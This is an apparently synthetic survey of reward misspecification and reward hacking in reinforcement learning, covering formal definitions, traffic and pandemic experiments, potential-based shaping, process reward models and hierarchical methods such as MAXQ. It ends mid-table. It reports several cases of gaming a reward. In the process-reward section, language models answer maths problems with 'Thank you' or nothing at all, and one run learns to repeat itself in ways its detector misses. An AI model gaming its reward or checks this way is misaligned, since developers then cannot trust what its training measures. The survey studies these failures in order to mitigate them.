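# Reward misspecification and proxy optimisation in hierarchical and multi-agent reinforcement learning

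## Proxy rewards, hierarchies and teams: the basic notions

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. A designer has to write the reward down or estimate it from data. Because the designer's aim is often hard to measure, most rewards are proxies for that aim. Reward misspecification is the gap between the proxy and the aim. The gap takes particular forms when a designer divides the work between the levels of a hierarchy, where one part of the system sets tasks for another, or among the members of a team.

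Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, give an example from a traffic simulator in which cars on a ramp try to merge onto a highway. A standard model of human driving moves most of the cars. A learned controller sets the acceleration of the few self-driving cars, and it observes only the position and speed of those cars and of the cars directly in front of and behind them. The aim is short commutes without much acceleration, but in one version of the task, average speed replaces commute time in the reward. Controllers with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Controllers with larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp and leave them there. Highway cars greatly outnumber ramp cars, so this raised the average speed, but it also lengthened the average commute because the passengers on the ramp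 stayed stuck.

An invented example shows how average speed and average travel time can both rise. Suppose 20 highway cars and one ramp car each have a kilometre to drive. If the ramp car merges, all 21 cars drive at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds. If it waits on the ramp for the whole ten-minute simulation, the other 20 drive at 30 metres per second. The average speed rises from 25 to 28.6 metres per second, and the average travel time rises from 40 to about 60 seconds. This happens because a stopped car's effect on the average speed is limited to its share of the cars, while its travel time grows for as long as it waits.

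At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along one run, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of an immediate one. J(π) is the average return of π. The true reward measures what the designer wants, here short commutes with little acceleration, and is often unavailable during training. The proxy reward is the signal the agent trains on instead. Reward hacking, in the broad sense, means raising the proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward or leave it unchanged.

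### Definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered what they describe as the first formal definition. Fix an environment and a set of policies Π. The proxy and the true reward are hackable on Π if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, whether or not any learning algorithm would ever make that change.

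Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and omits only the kitchen, no such reversal exists, so the omission is safe. Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in value also depends on the numbers. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more proxy reward than cleaning only the kitchen (2 against 1) but less true reward (2.5 against 3).

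The safe cases depend on the robot either cleaning a room or not. If it can also act at random, the proxy that omits only the kitchen becomes hackable. A robot that cleans the attic with probability one half and does nothing else earns 0.5 under both rewards, while one that cleans only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies that may randomise, a non-constant proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If an agent can adjust those frequencies by small amounts in any direction, two rewards with different rankings will put some pair of policies in opposite orders. This remains true when only policies with nearly the best possible proxy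 return are considered. However, for any finite set of policies that differ in those frequencies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from how designers come to choose a proxy. A designer who picks average speed has ordinary driving in mind, and in ordinary driving high speeds and short commutes do go together. Laidlaw and colleagues represent that ordinary behaviour by a reference policy, π_ref (their own term is "base policy"). A reward qualifies as a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, is above zero. Outside those states the two rewards may differ by any amount. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy:

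J_true(π) < J_true(π_ref).

The definitions differ in simple cases. Suppose the reference policy has a return of 5 on both rewards. Training first reaches a policy with a proxy return of 8 and a true return of 10, then one with a proxy return of 12 and a true return of 6. By the definition of Skalse and colleagues, the pair of rewards is hackable, since the last change raised the proxy return and lowered the true return. By that of Laidlaw and colleagues, no hacking has occurred, because the final true return is still above the reference policy's 5. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, apply the term to single updates of a policy, so for them the second step is a hack and the first is not. If the proxy were instead the true reward with its sign reversed, Skalse and colleagues would call the pair hackable,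 while Laidlaw and colleagues would not count the reversed reward as a proxy at all. A policy that raises the proxy return and leaves the true return unchanged is hacking only in the broad sense, because all three formal definitions require a loss of true return.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", because it covers behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return, which training on the proxy is unlikely to produce. Their example is a robot learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely to solve climate change in the process. The version with a reference policy is easier to apply to a finished system, but the result depends on the choice of reference, and with a bad enough reference policy almost no behaviour counts as reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues overstate the case against the older definition when they write that a proxy passes it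 only if it equals the true reward up to scaling, since this leaves out the result for finite sets of policies.

### Nine proxies in four environments

Pan and colleagues ran the first systematic experiments on when hacking appears. Besides traffic, they used a pandemic simulator with data from Austin, Texas, a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. The agent tightens, loosens or maintains social distancing each day in the pandemic simulator, sets an insulin dose every five minutes in the diabetes simulator, and flies a plane over a river in Riverraid. Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies and sorted them into three kinds. In misweighting, the proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative weights. In ontological misspecification, it represents the same concept with a different quantity, such as speed instead of commute time. In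 misspecification of scope, it measures the right thing over too small an area or period, as when a city monitors only its highways and pushes congestion into side streets.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
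| Traffic | Speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Health cost weighted too low | Misweighting | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost ignored | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement weighted too low | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting included | Ontological | No | No |
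| Glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

True reward fell for five of the nine proxies, including three of the four ontological ones but only one of the four misweighted ones. Nine hand-made cases are too few to rank the kinds of proxy by how dangerous they are.

The main experiment varied the size of the agent's neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward and less true reward. Pan and colleagues then tested other ways of making an agent more capable. Finer control over acceleration in the traffic task barely changed the proxy reward but lowered the true reward. More testing in the pandemic task, which gives the agent a better picture of the infections, had the same effect, but a slight one. Longer training in Riverraid first raised both rewards and then lowered the true reward. The Riverraid proxy underweights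 smooth movement, a flaw that had done no harm when only network size changed. A "no" in the table for one way of adding capability therefore may not hold for another.

In four cases the true reward dropped sharply at a certain network size, and the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively at the same point. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions. The stopped cars on the ramp are one example. In the pandemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions before any visible signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low, but did political damage that the proxy ignored. Plotting true reward against size for the smaller agents would have given little warning of these drops.

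In Riverraid, a wrong proxy did no damage. Among agents trained to stay alive and shoot little, the larger ones passed more checkpoints and scored more points, although some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of a level, where it survives without shooting. In the diabetes task, the true reward is the expected cost to a poor patient, and the proxy is medical risk. Larger networks reduced the risk by giving more insulin, but with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, the safer treatment cost more. Which reward is the true one depends on whose aim the system is meant to serve, and Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same simulator with health as the true reward and the price of insulin in the proxy.

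Hacking can occur even when the proxy correlates positively with the true reward. Pan and colleagues computed this correlation over 30 runs of each policy they examined and found it clearly positive in most cases. The exception was the ramp, where speed and the true reward correlated negatively. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for speed in the traffic simulator. The two findings are compatible because Pan and colleagues compared whole runs of the learning agents, while Laidlaw and colleagues compared single states and actions under a controller that drives much as people do.

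Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without access to the true reward, by measuring how far a policy's actions differ from those of a trusted policy. Each of their detectors scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### Later work on correlated proxies

If a proxy is good where the reference policy goes and unreliable elsewhere, an obvious remedy is to keep the agent near the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues made this exact. The occupancy of a policy is the share of its time, discounted like the return, that it spends on each combination of state and action. A quantity called the χ² divergence measures how far the occupancy of the new policy lies from that of the reference. It is 0 if they are equal, 1 if the new policy keeps to one half of what the reference does (by frequency, in the same proportions), and 4 if it keeps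 to one fifth. Measure each gain over the reference policy in standard deviations of the reward concerned. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If the divergence is 4 and the proxy gain is unchanged, the bound falls to −0.25, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. The bound holds only if the policy does nothing that the reference policy never does.

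This suggests training on the proxy reward minus a penalty for divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in three of the environments above and two new ones. In one of the new environments, a language model writes replies for a small reward model trained on human preferences, and a larger reward model serves as the true reward. In the other, a robot waters tomatoes on a grid and can stand in a spot from which every tomato appears watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

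| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone always did worse than the reference policy, by a factor of 25 in traffic. Training with the penalty always improved on the reference policy, closing about 84 per cent of the gap between that policy and training on the true reward in traffic, but about 11 per cent in the pandemic. The more common penalty, on differences in the choice of action at each step, did worse in the four environments where the two penalties differ. For example, giving slightly less insulin at each dose is a small change in action, but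 over many doses it takes a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train the language model on the "true" reward, because with enough optimisation the agent could hack that reward too.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found weaknesses in this method. Its policies still spent time in states that the reference policy never reaches, because the network that estimates the divergence received too little training; more training reduced the problem. They also object that Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the penalty's strength, which a designer could not do in practice. Liu and colleagues' method trains the policy against the worst reward that still has correlation r with the proxy. It does better than the older method in that worst case, which is expected because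 it optimises for it, and stays competitive on the true reward. The designer must still supply a value for r, and Liu and colleagues chose values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

Opryshko and colleagues object to using a reference policy, because an agent that must stay near it cannot improve much on it. Before learning from a new experience, their agent simulates a period of training with it and one without it. The agent scores both resulting policies by its current estimate of return and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. On four grid tasks and three simulated robot-control tasks, this method performed almost as well as training on the true reward. However, it needs a starting set of experiences free of reward hacking, and in most of the experiments the scoring step used the environment's true dynamics. In the tomato task, the method worked only when the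 scoring model could distinguish a watered tomato from one that merely looked watered, and failing to make that distinction was much of the proxy's original error.

### Hierarchies and teams

All of these experiments have one learner and one reward. In a two-level hierarchy, a manager chooses subtasks, which are parts of the task with their own goals and end conditions, and a worker carries them out. On the ramp, a manager might choose "empty the ramp". The worker would then set accelerations until no cars were left there, and the manager would choose again. The worker needs a reward for emptying the ramp, and the designer can get this second reward wrong even if the first is right. For example, a worker might empty the ramp by backing its cars out the way they came.

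Pan and colleagues used a single policy to steer all the self-driving cars. If each car has its own policy instead, the task becomes one for a cooperative team. Each agent then acts on local observations, such as its own speed and the distance to its neighbours. The joint action is the combination of all the agents' actions at one moment, and every agent receives the same team reward in full. The agents' policies form a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own expected return by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. The best policies for a team reward always form an equilibrium, but worse ones can too. Suppose two cars receive a team reward of 10 if both merge, 6 if both wait, and 0 if only one merges. Both waiting is an equilibrium because a car that merges alone lowers the reward from 6 to 0.

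Those two cars may stay at 6 for ever even if their reward is correct. This problem is easily mistaken for misspecification but needs a different remedy. When a reward is right but hard to learn from, because it comes late or rarely or requires several agents to change at once, a better learner achieves a higher true reward. Designers can also help by working out each agent's contribution to the team reward or by adding a bonus for progress. The bonus leaves the best policy unchanged if they derive it from a potential function, which assigns a number to each state. When the reward is wrong, as with speed on the ramp, a better learner is likely to make things worse, and the telltale sign is that the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls.

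Agents can also do badly because their rewards conflict, even when each reward captures exactly what its owner wants. Suppose two drivers meet at a merge and each cares only about their own delay. If both yield, they lose 10 seconds each, and if both push in, they lose 25 each. If only one pushes in, that driver loses 5 seconds and the other loses 30. Pushing in is better for each driver whatever the other does, so both do it and lose 50 seconds in total instead of 20. Better driving or learning would not change this. If both are instead penalised for their combined delay, yielding is better for each whatever the other does, and their rewards no longer conflict. Any error in how the designer measures the combined delay then affects both drivers' rewards.

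## Bonuses for progress and when they change the best policy

A task that gives a reward only at the end is hard to learn, because an untrained agent may act for a long time without reaching the reward. Designers therefore often add a shaping bonus, an extra reward for something that usually leads to success, such as getting closer to the goal. The bonus is a proxy for success, so an agent may be able to collect it without finishing the task, even if the reward for finishing is right.

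Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, which cover the 1999 paper of the same title. In that paper, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out when such bonuses are safe. They also described a soccer player trained by David Andre and Astro Teller. It was rewarded for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer, and it learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as possible.

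A bonus for progress can make circling more rewarding than reaching the goal. Suppose an agent stands in a corridor, five steps from a goal worth 1. It earns a bonus of 1 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step back, and the discount factor is 0.9. If it walks straight to the goal, it earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 = 4.10 in bonuses and 0.656 for the goal, or 4.75 in total. If it steps forward and back for ever, it earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26. Walking straight to the goal earns more than this loop only if the goal is worth more than about 1.78.

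That is still not enough to make finishing the best plan. The agent can walk four steps, to just short of the goal, and then step back and forth there, which earns 6.55. Finishing beats this plan only if the goal is worth more than about 3.74. Without discounting, there may be no goal reward large enough. In Klassen's example, each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step to the right adds a bonus of 3. A step right then earns 2 and a step left earns −1, so the agent gains 1 from each pair and can collect more than 100 by repeating them for long enough.

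Bonuses that an agent can earn only once are less dangerous than repeated ones, but they can still change what it does. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models, contrasts one-time bonuses for milestones with bonuses paid at every step, which can favour longer runs or a delayed finish. In the corridor, a two-step detour delays the goal and lowers its discounted value from 0.66 to 0.53. An agent would still make that detour for a one-time bonus of 1. A bonus for every helper model that a language-model system starts is a repeated bonus, like the one for steps.

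### Bonuses built from a potential function

The bicycle's designers could have charged for riding away what they paid for riding closer. Ng, Harada and Russell gave this idea an exact form. Assign a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s. For a move from s to s′, pay the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the same discount factor as in the return. Over a run of T steps, the discounted bonuses are

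[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)].

In the discounted sum of the bonuses, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the run never ends and the potential is bounded, the first term goes to zero, so the total bonus is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does.

If the potential in the corridor is minus the distance to the goal, it is −5 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first step forward then gives a bonus of 0.9 × (−4) + 5 = 1.4, and stepping back gives 0.9 × (−5) + 4 = −0.5. All three plans now receive exactly 5 in bonuses, so they differ only in the reward for reaching the goal.

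| Plan | Goal reward alone | With 1 per forward step | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 0.66 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Step forward and back from the start | 0 | 5.26 | 5.00 |
| Walk four steps, then step back and forth | 0 | 6.55 | 5.00 |

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that loops do not always earn a bonus of zero, although the result is often stated that way. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that stands still twenty steps from the goal receives a bonus of 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2 at every step. Over an endless run, the discounted total is 20. Walking to the goal also earns a discounted total of 20 in bonuses, so the loop gives no advantage.

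A second proof uses Q*(s, a), the best return an agent can get after taking action a in state s. Klassen subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines Q* and shows that the result is the defining equation for the task with the bonus. So the bonus changes Q*(s, a) into Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, the best action in each state stays the same.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a potential-based bonus leaves the best policies unchanged for any transition probabilities and any base reward (the reward before the bonus). They also proved the converse, that a bonus on transitions must have this form if it is to leave the best policies unchanged in every such task, apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant to it. Other bonuses can still leave the best policies unchanged in particular tasks. For example, when the goal is worth 4, the bonus of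 1 per forward step does not change the best plan, but the designer had to know the task's numbers to be sure of that.

The bonus subtracts the same amount from every policy's return, so it preserves the ranking of all policies. If the base reward is the true reward, the reward with the bonus added is therefore unhackable, as Skalse and colleagues define the term.

### Runs that end

If a run ends after T steps, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains and depends on where and when the run ended. Suppose a car can follow a ten-step road to a goal worth 1, or take a three-step shortcut into a ditch beside the goal, where the run ends with no reward. The designer uses closeness to the goal as the potential, which is 0 at the start, 9 in the ditch and 10 at the goal. With γ = 0.9, the road earns 0.39 for the goal and a leftover bonus of 0.9¹⁰ × 10 = 3.49, a total of 3.87. The ditch earns 0.9³ × 9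 = 6.56, so the bonus makes the ditch the better choice.

The remedy is to set the potential of every final state to zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits this condition to Marek Grześ (2017). The last move into the ditch then cancels the bonuses earned on the way, and the totals become 0.39 and 0. A non-zero final potential is harmless only if it adds the same amount to every run. Klassen's example gives the goal a potential of 9, which is harmless because there is no discounting and every run ends at the same goal.

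Designers still miss this condition. In *PhysEDA* (2026), an agent places components in an electronic layout, with a potential designed to correlate with the simulator's reward. The paper claims that the best policy stays the same, yet says that the total correction depends on the final layout. Unless every finished layout has the same potential, the correction rewards some layouts more than others and can change the best policy.

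### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem compares the task with and without the bonus, and does not establish whether the base reward captures the designer's aim. On the ramp, where average speed was the proxy, a potential-based bonus for merging would shift the returns of parking and merging by the same amount, so parking would still have the higher return. A better potential would only help the agent learn to park sooner. To make merging the best policy, the designer has to change the base reward or add a bonus that does not cancel.

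The theorem also does not guarantee that a learner will find the best policy. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as an agent that has no bonus but starts with its Q estimates raised by the potential. The bonus therefore acts as an initial guess about which states are good. A bad guess only slows learning for a single agent that explores enough to correct its estimates, but an agent with a short training run may never correct it.

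The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. With that potential, the best action in every state has a value of 0 and all others are negative, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. A designer who knew those values would not need to train the agent, so Ng, Harada and Russell used rough estimates. In a grid where a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and each step has a reward of −1, they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which gives −10 for a state eight steps away. In another grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before reaching the goal, and the potential rose with each subgoal completed. A bonus based on such a potential rewards progress through the parts of a task without changing the best policy for the whole, whereas pseudo-rewards, which are used only inside a subtask, can change it.

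### Several learners

With several learners, the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, so the natural goal is to preserve the set of Nash equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based bonuses do this. When the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent's bonus shifts the return of each of its policies by the same −Φ(s₀), so its best replies stay the same. This holds for every agent, however many of them receive a bonus.

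Devlin and Kudenko used a two-agent game to test whether bonuses affect which equilibrium the agents reach. The first agent chooses between a safe option, which leads to a reward of 9, and a risky one. After the risky choice, both agents pick a or b at the same time, and the reward is 10 if their picks match and −10 if they do not.

| Outcome | Reward | Equilibrium? | Reward plus a bonus that does not cancel |
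|---|---|---|---|
| Risky option, same letter | 10 | Yes | 20 |
| Risky option, different letters | −10 | No | 30 |
| Safe option | 9 | Yes | 9 |

Pairs of agents settled on the best outcome 72 per cent of the time without any bonus, every time with a potential that was high for matching, and never with a potential that was high for mismatching. In the last case, they settled on the safe option, which was an equilibrium even without the bonus, and did not learn to mismatch. A further group received a bonus of 10 for entering the risky state and 30 for a mismatch, with nothing taken back. Mismatching then gave the highest reward, as the last column of the table shows, and the agents learned to mismatch.

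Agents with the bad potential settled after about 10,000 rounds, compared with 29,000 for agents without a bonus, so fast convergence did not show that the bonus was helping. The bad potential does little damage in this game because the safe option gives a reward of 9 instead of 10. The theorem does not limit the damage in other games, because it preserves every equilibrium of the base reward, including very poor ones, and a potential can steer a team to any of them.

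### Rewards for single reasoning steps

A language model that works through a maths problem in writing also receives its reward late. The state is the question plus the steps written so far, and an action is the next step. The outcome reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. To give earlier feedback, developers train a second model, called a process reward model, to score each step. If training adds up these scores, they don't cancel out, and the language model can increase its total reward by writing more of whatever scores well.

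Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Stop Summation*, where models learned to plan without solving anything. The researchers trained a process reward model on human judgements of single steps, then used it to train several versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, on about 8,000 maths problems. The reward model gave higher scores to steps that plan a solution than to steps that carry it out. Suppose a response has three planning steps that each score 0.8, a wrong calculation that scores −0.4 and a last step that scores 0.2. If each step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later ones, the credits are 2.2, 1.4, 0.6, −0.2 and 0.2. Training then makes the planning steps more likely and the attempted calculation less likely, even though the response failed.

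Cheng and colleagues proposed judging a response by its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the lowest score as its credit, and later steps get 0. In the example, the credits become −0.4 for the first four steps and 0 for the last, so planning that leads to a wrong calculation loses credit too. In practice, they multiply each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T) and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. With T = 0.1, the value they used in their experiments, the wrong calculation gets more than 99 per cent of the weight.

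The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter maths version of the model. Accuracy is the average over five sets of competition-level problems. A checked answer is one that a program compares with the known solution.

| Training signal | Accuracy (%) | Course of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | – |
| Step scores, summed | About 30 at step 80 | Collapse at step 25 |
| Summed, with checked answers for a tenth of the problems | About 30 at step 80 | Collapse at step 25 |
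| Step scores, minimum | 48.3 | Hacking at step 270 |
| Minimum, with checked answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 | Stable |
| Checked answers only | 48.3 | Stable |

Cheng and colleagues report an average of 49.3 for the minimum alone, but the five scores they list average 48.3, the same as for checked answers only. The minimum reached a given accuracy in about 30 per cent of the training steps, so its advantage on this model is speed. The mixed method's lead comes almost entirely from one of the five problem sets, where accuracy rose from 60 to 82.5 per cent. On the two other models they trained, the mixed method beat the minimum alone by two or three points. Except for the summed runs, these accuracies all come from the best saved version of each model. A developer with only the step scores could not have identified that version, because in the hacked run the step scores kept rising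 while the share of correct answers fell.

At step 270, the model hacked the reward by answering maths questions with "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing at all. The process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening cannot reflect whether a solution follows. Taking the minimum score does not prevent this, because a further step can lower a response's minimum but never raise it, which rewards leaving out doubtful steps. Summing the scores rewards extra high-scoring steps, but only if their scores are positive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the logarithm of the probability that a step is correct as one possible step reward. That number is never above zero, so even a sum of such rewards favours short responses.

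Models can also exploit rewards for answers that a program checks. In another run, with the weight of the step scores doubled, responses that the checking program accepted became long and repetitive at training step 361, and training collapsed by step 365. Cheng and colleagues tried giving no reward to accepted responses that a detector marked as repetitive, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

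Surveys from 2026 treat these failures as a general problem of step scores. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists reasoning without solving, too few or too short steps, and meaningless repetition, but it draws partly on Cheng and colleagues and so adds little independent evidence. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a subtler case in which models write intermediate conclusions that the scoring model rates as sound but that have no bearing on the final answer. This may happen because process reward models often respond to shallow signs of consistency, a finding that *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports from earlier work.

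Potential functions are another way to score steps. Let the potential be the estimated chance that the solution so far will lead to a correct answer, and let γ be 1. Suppose the estimate is 0.3 for the bare question, 0.3 after a step that restates it, and then 0.6 and 0.9 after the next two steps. The three steps receive bonuses of 0, 0.3 and 0.3, so restating the question earns nothing. When the response ends, the potential drops to zero and the model loses 0.9, so a correct response earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 in total and an incorrect one −0.3. The gap is 1, the same as with the outcome reward alone. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) uses this method, with a zero potential at the end and a matching discount, and proves that the best actions are unchanged.

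If the designer leaves out the final loss of 0.9, the model keeps whatever it gained by raising the estimate, even when the answer is wrong. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a learned score for reasoning quality as its potential, and the bonuses for a whole response add up to the score of the finished response. The paper calls this invariant, but Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem covers it only if all finished responses get the same score. Otherwise, the bonus acts as a second outcome reward, which a model can raise by producing reasoning that the scorer rates highly. *TACO* (2026) makes a weaker claim about its bonus, which compares how well a model can answer before and after it uses a tool. The paper describes the link to potentials as a soundness argument, not a guarantee for the whole method, because its training rescales rewards within groups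 of responses and its measure of progress is approximate.

The guarantee may not hold if the potential changes during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* cites a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that it still holds, while *Length Value Model* (2026) says that it no longer applies directly if the potential is trained together with the policy. These claims can both be right. The terms cancel if the agent loses the same amount on leaving a state as it gained on entering it, but if an update in between lowers the potential from 5 to 4, the agent keeps the extra 1.

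Some designers break the cancellation on purpose. *SHAPE* (2026) argues that a reward for correct answers takes no account of their length, so preserving its best policy also preserves verbosity. The method uses a smaller discount factor for longer stretches of reasoning. If that factor is 0.95 and the potential stays at 0.8, the penalty for the stretch is 0.04, but if the potential stays at 0.1, the penalty is only 0.005. A model is therefore penalised more for padding when it is close to an answer than when it is still searching. The paper proves that correct solutions of any length still receive more reward than incorrect ones, so a model cannot increase its reward by replacing correct answers with short, wrong ones.

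## Subtask goals and the task as a whole

In a hierarchy, a worker that maximises the reward for its own subtask can make the whole task go worse, even when the reward for the whole task is right.

### Options

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) described subtasks as options. An option consists of the states in which it can start, a policy, and a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state. For example, "open the door" can start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open. The manager picks an option as if it were a single action, then picks again when it ends.

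The designer can fix the options' policies in advance, so that only the manager learns. If the worker is to learn too, it needs a reward for ending in a good state. Sutton and colleagues assign a subgoal value g(s) to each state s in which the option can end. The worker maximises the usual discounted sum of the rewards it collects on the way and the subgoal value of the state where it stops. They tested this in a grid of rooms joined by hallways, where each option led from a room to one particular hallway. The subgoal value was 1 for reaching that hallway and 0 for leaving by the other.

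### The MAXQ decomposition

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) gives the full account of MAXQ, a method Dietterich first published in 1998. A MAXQ subtask has an end condition, a set of actions, which can include other subtasks, and a pseudo-reward for each state in which it can end. In the paper's main example, a taxi on a five-by-five grid has to pick up and deliver a passenger. Each action gives a reward of −1, and a delivery gives 20. The whole task, Root, uses the subtasks Get and Put, and both use Navigate, which drives the taxi to a given square.

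MAXQ splits the value of an action into two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a).

Q(i, s, a) is the expected return within subtask i if the agent does a, which can be a single move or a whole subtask, in state s and then follows its policy until i ends. It is the sum of V(a, s), the expected reward while a runs, and the completion function C(i, s, a), the expected reward from the end of a to the end of i. If a is itself a subtask, V(a, s) splits in the same way, so the value of the whole task is a sum with one completion term for each level.

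Suppose the passenger is waiting one square north of the taxi, and the destination is seven moves from there.

| Term | Value | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| V(North, s) | −1 | The move north |
| C(Navigate, s, North) | 0 | The rest of the drive to the passenger |
| C(Get, s, Navigate) | −1 | Picking the passenger up |
| C(Root, s, Get) | 12 | Seven moves, putting the passenger down, and 20 for the delivery |

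The sum is 10, but when the taxi chooses a direction, it compares only the terms for the move and the rest of the drive. Ignoring the other two terms, which belong to the levels above, does no harm here because Navigate can end on only one square.

### Recursive and hierarchical optimality

A hierarchical policy consists of one policy for each subtask. Dietterich calls it hierarchically optimal if no policy the hierarchy allows has a higher return on the whole task. It is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask's own rewards, given the policies of the subtasks below it. Even a hierarchically optimal policy may be worse than the best overall policy, which the hierarchy may not allow. MAXQ's learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy, which can be much worse than a hierarchically optimal one. According to Dietterich, earlier researchers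 missed the difference because each of their subtasks could end in only one state.

His illustration is a room with two doors. In the version below, a robot has to leave the room and reach a goal outside it, and it receives a reward of −1 for each step.

| | Door A | Door B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the door | 3 | 5 |
| Steps from the door to the goal | 10 | 4 |
| Total cost | 13 | 9 |
| Worker's return, pseudo-reward 0 at both doors | −3 | −5 |
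| Worker's return, pseudo-reward −10 at A and −4 at B | −13 | −9 |

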